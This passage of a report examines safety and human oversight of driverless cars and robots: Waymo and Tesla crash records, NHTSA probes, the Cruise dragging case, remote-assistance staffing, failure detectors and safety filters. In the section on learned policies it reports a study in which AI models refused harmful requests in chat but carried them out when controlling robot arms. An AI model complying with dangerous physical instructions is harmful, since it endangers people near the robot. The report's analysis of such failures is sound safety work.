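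Tesla's count of zero also excludes crashes in which another vehicle made first contact. In one example Tesla gives, an SUV was struck and thrown into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and an occupant went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, and almost half of its total are front-to-rear collisions. Many of those might not be counted under Tesla's rule.

Tesla's earlier record looks much worse, but the comparison is no fairer. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles for the Austin service, or one every 57,000 miles. That count includes any reportable crash, however minor, and safety monitors were aboard for much of the time. By autumn, NHTSA had 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article produced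 partly with AI. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate from those 43 reports without the monitored miles.

These crash rates reflect both the software and the staff who support it. Neither company's safety figures include how often a car needed remote help, so they can't be used to calculate an MTBI.

### What the regulator is still investigating

Waymo's longest-running problem is with school buses. According to its recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the fault came from a feature meant to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The car stopped correctly, then calculated that it might be blocking the bus and drove on. A software update reached every affected car by 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after that date, and in November 2026 it opened a review of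 whether the repair had worked (NHTSA, 2026). The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

A separate investigation concerns a Waymo that hit a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, after she ran into the road. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's argument that its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before hitting her, while an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. That calculation starts when the child came into view, so it doesn't address whether a careful driver would already have been going slower past double-parked cars at drop-off time, which is close to what NHTSA is asking. Waymo has also issued recalls this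 year over flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

Tesla's most serious case involves FSD's response when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras. The software should detect the problem and alert the driver. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it failed to do so in time in nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla wrote an update, but NHTSA's analysis found that it would have affected only three of the nine. Drivers who take over only when warned cannot protect against a fault that also disables the warning.

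NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2025, after 58 reports of Tesla's FSD breaking traffic laws, for instance by running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to 新浪汽车's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deaths in federal filings where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on. The filings are too heavily redacted to show what part the software played.

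The robotaxis have faced milder scrutiny so far. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified a car without manual controls (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A petition also alleges that about 1,000 robotaxis speed in school zones. The agency has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, according to La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026).

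### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began its usual response of pulling over. The car dragged the woman, who was underneath it, about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph before it stopped again.

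Engineers had programmed the car to pull over for safety, since that is normally the cautious choice. Almost any human driver would have known not to move the car. The software had no working representation of a woman under the car, and the remote staff had no chance to step in before it moved.

Cruise's response did as much damage to the company as the incident itself. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators and city officials the next day. Staff played a video in those meetings and relied on it to show the dragging, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. In November 2024 Cruise admitted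 to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, and the following month General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.

The crash also drew attention to how much help the cars had been getting. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, responded that the cars received remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time, and that the car often resolved the problem before a person had looked at it. Both accounts can be true, because at an average of 10 mph the cars would need two to four sessions an hour, which could total less than two minutes, or about 3% of the time. Passengers, and perhaps some regulators, had seen an empty driver's seat and had no way to know how often the cars were getting help.

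IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but had no mileage with which to calculate a rate.

### What would isolate the effect of end-to-end learning

Neither Waymo's record nor Tesla's rapid growth shows whether separate checks work better than end-to-end learning, because the companies differ in more than software design. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, maintains that cameras alone cannot reach Waymo's level of safety. If he is right, Tesla could adopt Waymo's software design and still do worse in fog. The companies also differ in their maps, streets, speeds and testing before launch, and in how readily their cars stop for help.

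In *Article 39*, its safety dashboard for FSD, Tesla compares supervised FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves, and claims 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes. The cars are alike, but drivers choose when to switch the system on and take over when it errs, so the result measures the software and a supervising human together. The comparison is also between a computer and a person, so it doesn't show whether one way of building the software is better than another.

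A proper test would put two controllers in the same fleet, one trained end to end and one with separately trained stages. Both would use the same sensors, maps, safety checks and remote staff, and a random draw would decide which one drove each car each day. If the expected crash rates are λ₁ and λ₂ per million miles, the distance each controller has to cover, in millions of miles, is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ − λ₂)²

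for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose one controller matches Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the other has half as many. Each would need about 70 million miles. DSHR's Blog puts Waymo's driving at around 380,000 miles a day in August 2026, so the whole trial would take a year. If one controller were only a quarter safer, it would take almost five.

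No company has announced such a trial, and none has much reason to build a second complete controller just for research. A shorter trial could compare how often each controller brakes hard or requests remote help. Both happen far more often than injuries, so the trial would show within weeks which controller needs less human work. It would be weaker evidence about injuries, because a car that never asked for help would score well even if it failed to stop for a school bus.

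## Supervising many robots with few people

Remote help saves labour only if one person can look after several robots. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Whether warehouse or household robots could manage with so few agents depends on how often they need help, how long each call takes, and whether many need help at once.

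### From constant watching to later review

Companies can reduce the attention each robot gets in stages:

- One person watches one robot. This is normal in training, and Tesla's first robotaxis worked this way. It costs an hour of labour per hour of operation, however good the policy is.
- One person watches several robots. An operator who looks at ten screens in turn, for six seconds each, leaves every robot unwatched for 54 seconds at a time.
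- Robots call when they need help, and nobody watches in between. Waymo mostly works this way. Software now has to notice the trouble, so a robot with an undetected fault gets no help at all.
- Staff review recordings or finished work afterwards. This suits jobs like folding napkins, where someone can redo a bad item later. Suppose a new fault spoils 1% of the 150 items a robot handles per hour, and a reviewer checks one item in 20. It takes about 13 hours on average to find the first spoiled item, and by then the robot has spoiled about 20.

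### How many robots one operator can help

Suppose ten robots each call once an hour and a call takes four minutes on average. The operator is busy for 40 minutes an hour, a load of 67%, which sounds comfortable. But calls come at random and some take longer than others, so a robot often has to wait while the operator helps another. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average wait is

W = ρ / (μ − λ),

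where λ is the number of calls per hour, μ is the number the operator could handle in an hour of continuous work, and ρ = λ/μ is the load. Here λ is 10 and μ is 15, so the wait is 0.67/5 of an hour, or 8 minutes. Each call therefore stops a robot for 12 minutes in all, and on average two of the ten robots are standing still.

| Robots | Calls per robot per hour | Operators | Load on each operator | Average wait |
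|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 133% | keeps growing |
| 20 | 1 | 2, sharing all calls | 67% | 3.2 minutes |

Halving the call rate cuts the wait to a quarter, so improving the policy reduces waiting more than proportionally. Two operators who share twenty robots also do much better than two who look after ten each, because neither sits idle while robots queue for the other. This favours large support centres if every operator can help every robot.

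The model overestimates waits for small fleets because it assumes that stopped robots keep making new calls. If they don't, the average wait for ten robots is about 4 minutes instead of 8. With twenty robots and one operator, the queue levels off with nearly six robots out of service at any time.

### The San Francisco power cut

The model also assumes that calls are independent, which is a more serious error. If ten robots call one operator at the same moment, they wait 18 minutes on average and the last waits 36, even though the operator still gets only ten calls that hour.

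On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests piled up faster than agents could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service.

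According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. These numbers are consistent with Waymo's, because a car could cross several dark intersections and stall at the next.

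Such a surge quickly overwhelms a support centre. If 1,500 cars call 70 agents at once, each agent has about 21 calls to answer. The last car waits about ten minutes if each call takes 30 seconds, and well over an hour if each takes four minutes. Stanford CIS points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first instead of answering calls in order.

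Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Its main fix was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they ask for confirmation less often, which helps in the next power cut but not necessarily in a flood or an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators should set rules for remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars each operator handles or when it would add capacity, although it had already published its worldwide numbers.

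Robots in other fleets are also likely to need help at the same time, because robots running the same policy have the same weaknesses. If a supplier changes the tape on its cartons, every arm in a warehouse may need help within the same few minutes. With only enough operators for an average hour, most of the arms would have to wait.

### Detecting that something is wrong

A robot that calls for help needs software that detects likely failures. A common sign is disagreement between predictions. Engineers can train several networks on different parts of the data and call a person when their outputs diverge. Running several copies of a large VLA takes a lot of compute, so a lighter method draws several action chunks from one model, or compares successive chunks where they overlap in time. If the policy plans to move left and then, a moment later, right, it may be failing. But disagreement can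 also be harmless, for instance when a flow-matching policy could pass an obstacle on either side.

Repeated sampling also makes π0 about 1.5 times slower when it draws ten chunks instead of one, according to *SAFE* (2025). The paper describes a detector that avoids this delay. A small network computes a failure score from the values in the VLA's last layer in less than a millisecond. It learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts, and nobody has to label when an attempt went wrong.

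The developers tested SAFE on a real arm with 13 tasks, recording 30 successes and 30 failures for each. They trained it on ten tasks and held out the other three. They then measured the chance that SAFE would give a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, which would be 50% for guessing. It was 87% on the tasks SAFE had trained on and 64% on the others. SAFE beat every alternative they tried, but it did worse on unfamiliar tasks, where the policy is also most likely to fail.

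Later detectors combine several signals. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses two that need little computation. One works well when a robot makes fast, jerky movements in an unfamiliar situation, and the other works better when a robot keeps repeating the same action. Only the combination was reliable across tasks. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a test for erratic actions with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. Its developers caution that combining detectors can add false alarms and does not guarantee that every failure is caught.

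Results on physical robots remain mixed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a monitor that caught 99% of 77 failures in its main test of π0.5, with false alarms in 3% of 88 successful attempts. On a physical robot, it caught 8 of 11 failures in a stove task and 8 of 14 in a cup task, with one false alarm in each. In the cup task, it caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise.

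Even a false-alarm rate of 3% creates a lot of work when failures are rare. A robot that makes 150 attempts an hour and fails 1% of them would set off about 1.5 real alarms an hour and 4.5 false ones. With three false alarms for every real one, an operator may eventually dismiss a real one.

*RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging a monitor by what happens after it raises an alarm. Its test restores the robot to an earlier state and compares the resources needed to complete the task with different interventions. By this standard, an accurate monitor can still be useless if it predicts failures too late for anyone to prevent them. An early alarm can also do harm by interrupting a robot that would have recovered by itself.

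### Asking with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into a set of answers that includes the correct one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do next. In their system, KnowNo, a language model proposes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. The procedure is as follows:

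1. The developers collect N example situations and label the correct option y in each situation x. They calculate a score κ = 1 − f(x, y), where f is the model's confidence in the correct option. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
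3. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, the threshold is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 20%. Suppose someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. If the model's confidence is 55% for the plastic bowl and 30% for the metal one, the robot asks which one to use. If the figures are 90% and 5%, the robot picks up the plastic bowl.

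The guarantee is

P(the correct option is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 401 scores, so it has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of ranking in the first 341. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In tests based on an office kitchen, the robot needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L language model and 86% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

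For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues treat the whole sequence as one example and use the step where the model was least confident in the correct option. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75%, the arm succeeded in 74%, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help in 92% of the trials, so a person had to be available for almost every one.

The guarantee also covers only the robot's choice of plan. In the kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry the plan out. New situations must resemble the calibration examples, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another. Finally, the person has to answer correctly, and people sometimes make mistakes, as the Waymo agent did when misjudging the school bus in Austin.

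SAFE uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold. This guarantees a limit on false alarms during successful attempts, but not on how many failures the detector misses. The guarantee also failed on unfamiliar tasks, where SAFE gave more false alarms than the chosen limit on three of five benchmarks.

### Deciding which robot gets help first

If several robots call at once, somebody has to choose an order. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, compared ways of sharing 10 supervisors among 100 simulated robots. Software gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends free supervisors to the highest. They judged each method by its return on human effort,

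(M / N) × R / (1 + H),

where M is the number of supervisors, N the number of robots, R the total reward the fleet earns and H the total time people spend helping.

Their best method gave priority to stuck robots, then to robots whose networks predicted conflicting actions, then to those likely to get stuck soon. At the start of training, though, it left stuck robots idle so that supervisors could steer the others, and these demonstrations improved the policy that all the robots shared. The method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Its advantage was smaller with a simulated hand that turned a cube. Hoque and colleagues suspect that quick resets only gave robots that couldn't yet do the task another chance to drop the cube.

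In a physical test with four arms and two people, the method was only slightly better than the alternatives. The supervisors in simulation were trained programs that needed no time to move between robots or assess the situation. A real operator first has to work out what the robot was doing. If this adds one minute to each four-minute call in the ten-robot example, the load rises to 83% and the average wait increases from 8 minutes to 25.

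### Why rare interventions go badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for faults and taking over in the most difficult cases. Operators who rarely do the job by hand lose the skill they need when they take over. Bainbridge also noted that even motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens.

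The classic evidence comes from Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s. People spent two hours watching a pointer that moved in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each half hour after that.

A better policy makes the operator's job harder, because it is difficult to stay alert and in practice when interventions are rare. The robot in the MTBI example needs about six interventions per shift, which is enough to keep its operator ready. If it needed a hundredth as many, the operator would step in about once every 17 shifts.

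On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been supervising the car for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. The software had detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. AZPM reported that the NTSB recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing on public roads.

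Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB recognised the cause but blamed the wrong party. The car had completed the test route 72 times without incident, so in his view a loss of vigilance was inevitable and Uber should have planned for it. His argument is persuasive about lapses of attention in general, but it excuses the operator less well, because looking at a phone is more than a lapse and 19 minutes is shorter than Mackworth's first half hour. Still, a company that relies on one person to watch an uneventful road should expect some of its operators to look away.

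Help on request partly avoids this problem, because an agent who serves dozens of cars answers routine questions all day and stays in practice. Emergencies are still rare for any one agent, and Waymo gives them to a special team based in the United States. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team can move a stopped car.

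### Delay and lost connections

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that the delay between a car and a remote agent is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters when an agent answers a question about a stationary car, but it matters a lot when someone steers remotely. It also matters when an operator corrects a robot arm that is squeezing a glass too hard, because the arm keeps squeezing until the correction arrives.

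Senator Markey asked seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the companies' delays varied and that each company apparently decides for itself how much delay is unsafe. Only Waymo had agents overseas, about half of them in the Philippines. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate and says he is working on legislation.

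If the connection fails completely, the robot has to reach a safe state without human help. A car can usually stop, though this caused problems in San Francisco when many cars stopped in traffic. The right response is less obvious for a robot arm, which may drop a hot pan if it lets go or keep someone's hand trapped if it holds on.

### Remote operators in the home

A remote operator has to see into the home to help a household robot, and 1X has made this arrangement part of its product. According to The Robot Report, its humanoid, NEO, costs $20,000, and owners can schedule a session with a company employee for any chore the robot doesn't know.

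SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article, describes how the sessions are supposed to work. The employee, based in the United States, wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through two cameras in the robot's head. They can connect only after the owner has booked the session and then allowed access by voice or phone. Lights around the robot's ears change colour while a person is in control. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms as off limits. SMARTmania notes that these protections are incomplete. Blurring a face does not hide the letters on the table, and NEO can't clean a bathroom it isn't allowed to enter.

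Reports differ on how much buyers have to share. Ynetnews' *NEO* reported that early customers would have to agree to let employees see inside their homes, and quoted the chief executive, Bernt Børnich: "If we don’t have your data, we can’t improve the product". SMARTmania says sharing data is optional. The company may have changed its terms, or the reports may concern different things, since live sessions and stored recordings need separate permission. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, where owners who share more get a more capable robot.

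According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, supporters compare the operator to a cleaner or an electrician, while sceptics worry about what a hacker could do with a robot in the home. The comparison is fair for a booked session with one employee, but less so for recordings, which the company can keep and copy afterwards.

1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had begun full-scale production. Its first year's output of over 10,000 robots had sold out in five days, and the first robots went to its laboratory and to internal home tests. In August, OODA Loop reported that 1X planned to deliver NEO by December but had not said which functions would work without a person. By November, the company expected the first owners' robots to do only basic chores alone, with cooking blocked entirely. It expected buyers outside the United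 States to wait until at least 2027.

NEO is slow even under remote control. In an early press test, with a person steering throughout, it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 employees working 40 hours a week in back-to-back sessions. Appointments prevent the random queues of the warehouse example, but they don't stop customers from wanting the same hours. 1X's own example of a job for an expert is getting the house ready for dinner guests, and many customers will want that on a Saturday afternoon.

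## Safeguards that work when nobody is watching

A household robot could hurt someone standing next to it before a remote operator noticed anything wrong. If nobody in the room is supervising, the robot needs safeguards that act within a fraction of a second, without requiring a person's decision.

### How a learned policy can hurt someone

- The policy acts confidently in an unfamiliar scene. It outputs commands for any image, however strange, and may move even when told to do nothing, as RoboArena's strongest policy did.
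- The robot uses too much force. A position command can keep the motors pushing even if the obstacle is somebody's fingers.
- The robot obeys a harmful instruction, or an ordinary one that is dangerous because of what is on the table.
- A robot on legs falls on someone.
- A sensor or a network connection fails. A robot that receives one-second action chunks over the internet could keep moving for most of a second after the connection drops.

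*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested obedience to harmful instructions in five scenes, each with an unsafe request. In one, the request is to put a can, which holds compressed air, on a burner. The researchers gave the same requests to seven general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in text and in a simulator. Six of the models also controlled a real two-armed robot. The researchers report that refusals in chat do not carry over to robot control.

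The instruction "put the can on the burner" sounds harmless, so a model can refuse it only if it recognises the can. One version of the test therefore gives the model a list of the objects in the scene, which helps to distinguish failing to notice the danger from noticing it and going ahead anyway. People may also deliberately try to make a robot misbehave, which is another reason to keep its safeguards separate from the model that takes instructions.

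### Injuries, near misses and allegations

The best-documented recent injuries happened at shows. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that a Unitree G1 humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, hit a kindergarten boy with a spinning kick after he leaned in close. The boy crouched in pain but reportedly had no serious injury. In March, a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi had injured another child with a swinging arm, and at a robot sports event a machine left its track and ran into a spectator.

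*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot in Xinjiang was functioning "as intended". If so, the safeguards around the robot failed. The robot was performing a programmed routine, so the kick is weak evidence about learned policies. A more accurate policy would not have prevented it, but a barrier or a distance sensor could have.

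The most serious claims about a humanoid with learned control come from a lawsuit and remain allegations. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, filed a complaint in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot generated forces twenty times the threshold of pain, which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter-inch deep in the steel door. According to the suit, Figure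 at first cooperated on an emergency stop button for staff working near the robots, then largely abandoned it.

Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, repeats the allegations in an AI-generated summary but does not confirm them. Even if the force measurement is right, it describes the force the hardware can produce in a test, which may be far more than the policy normally uses. It would still be the right number for designing a safeguard, because the safeguard has to work when the policy malfunctions.

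Nobody collects reports of robot injuries as systematically as NHTSA collects car crashes, so other incidents have probably gone unrecorded.

### How far away a moving robot has to stay

The simplest way to prevent a collision is to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. The distance this requires, called the separation distance, has three parts. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot's arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

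- The person keeps walking the whole time: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot moves at full speed until it reacts: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- It averages half its speed while braking: ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m.

The total is 0.89 m. If the sensor can be wrong by 10 cm, the robot needs 0.99 m, and more again if the sensor tracks a person's body but they may stretch out an arm. The other assumptions matter even more:

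| Situation | Distance needed, before allowances |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.89 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s, with the same brakes | 0.49 m |
| A child runs towards it at 3 m/s | 1.45 m |
| Robot takes 0.9 seconds to react | 2.97 m |

The last row is realistic if the policy has to detect the person. *FetchMan*'s policy acts on a new image every 0.8 seconds and processing takes another 0.1 seconds, so someone who appears just after an image is taken could go undetected for 0.9 seconds. Each extra second of reaction time adds 2.6 m to the distance needed, because both the person and the robot keep moving. Few kitchens have enough space for this, so something faster than a large model has to trigger the stop.

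Separation also rules out some useful work, such as handing someone a cup, because the arm has to stop whenever they come within 0.89 m. For such jobs, engineers limit speed and force so that contact does not injure anyone. An arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed removes three quarters of it. If Gruendel's allegations are true, the hardware of the robot in question could far exceed any such limit.

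### A filter between the policy and the motors

A robot that stops completely whenever someone comes near would get little done in a busy home. A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks the policy's commands and changes or blocks those that break a safety limit. One common design uses a control barrier function, a formula that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person and d is the distance between them, the function is

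h = d − 0.5.

The filter controls how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a rate chosen by the engineers. With α = 2 per second and a person who stands still, the robot's approach speed may be at most 2 × (d − 0.5). That allows 1.0 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m, and nothing at 0.5 m. A robot that starts at 1.0 m and always uses the highest permitted speed gets to 0.57 m after one second, then creeps closer without ever reaching the limit.

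At each control step, the filter looks for the command u closest to the policy's command u_π:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Suppose the robot is 0.7 m from someone and the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards them and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the policy's command is already safe, the filter doesn't change it. The filter doesn't depend on how the policy works or what the task is, so it can stay in place after each retraining.

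*VLSA* (2025) argues for adding a run-time safety layer to a VLA without retraining the model. Reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, with a penalty balanced against reward, so the robot's behaviour still depends on the network's output. A run-time layer applies an explicit constraint to every command.

The robot is guaranteed to keep its distance only under certain assumptions, including that it can brake as hard as the formula requires. On the curve above, the required deceleration in m/s² is twice the speed in m/s, so a robot moving at 1 m/s must be able to brake at 2 m/s². The robot in the separation example brakes at 3.3 m/s², so the filter would have to cap its approach speed at about 1.7 m/s.

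If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s when they are 1.0 m apart and at 1.4 m/s when they are 0.6 m apart. An arm bolted to a table soon runs out of room, and then no available command satisfies the condition. The separation calculation deals with this by including the person's walking speed from the start.

### When the filter and the policy share a camera

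Above all, the filter needs the correct distance. If the sensor reads 0.3 m too far, a person at 0.6 m appears to be at 0.9 m, and the filter allows 0.8 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s. The robot eventually comes within 0.2 m of them. Engineers can add a margin for errors of this size, but a margin doesn't help if the sensor fails to detect the person.

Suppose the policy and the filter use the same camera, and its image freezes when someone is 1.0 m away. The filter keeps calculating a safe speed of 1.0 m/s. The policy detects a clear path and drives the arm forward. One second later the arm hits the person, although both programs worked as designed. Glare causes a similar problem for Tesla's FSD.

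A second safeguard also helps much less when the same fault can make both fail. Suppose a policy drives the arm at someone once in 10,000 hours and the filter misses one such case in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a collision happens once in 10 million hours. If a tenth of these policy errors come from camera faults that also blind the filter, a collision happens about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

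Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. Safeguards that rely on the same camera share a weakness, because a camera fault can affect all of them at once.

The remedy is to give the filter its own sensor, preferably of another kind, such as a laser scanner at the robot's base or force sensors in its joints. The filter should also check each reading's age and treat a missing or old reading as if a person were close. The same rule covers a lost network connection, as long as the filter runs on the robot. The rule causes more unnecessary stops, and a person will have to restart the robot after some of them, so a safer filter can increase the number of interventions.

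### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power is a good emergency stop for a fixed arm, because brakes in the joints engage when the current stops and hold the arm in place. A humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so without power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall with evenly distributed mass toppled over, its head would hit the ground at about 7 m/s. A limp robot folds at the knees and lands less hard, but tens of kilograms of metal and battery still come down.

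The alternative is a controlled stop. The robot halts its task, slows its arms, keeps its balance, kneels or sits down, and only then switches off. In a layered controller like Figure's Helix 02, engineers could in principle stop the layers that choose movements while keeping the balance layer running. They could also put the arms and legs on separate power circuits, so that a hand can let go of someone without the legs collapsing.

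A controlled stop takes time and depends on working equipment. If kneeling takes two seconds, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 m before it finishes, and a toddler may already be under it. If the fault is in a leg motor, the battery or the balance software, the robot may be unable to kneel. Researchers therefore also study how to control a robot during hardware failures and falls, according to *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies. Such control might turn the robot away from a person or soften the landing. Physical precautions such as a lighter body, padding or a wheeled base are more dependable, as is a rule that keeps people out of the robot's falling range.

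When someone merely walks past a robot, standing still is often enough to keep them safe. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* says that its reasoning model for robots halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is Google's own finding. By the rule of three, even 300 correct stops out of 300 would not rule out a failure rate of 1%. On its page about the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, Google DeepMind describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also tells customers that it has not tested its models on every make of robot and that safe use is their responsibility.

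### Dangers that distance cannot measure

A robot can keep half a metre from everyone in the house and still serve peanuts to a guest who is allergic to them. Robotics researchers use the term semantic safety for following the common-sense rules that prevent such harm, which are too numerous to list in full. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces a benchmark called ASIMOV to test it.

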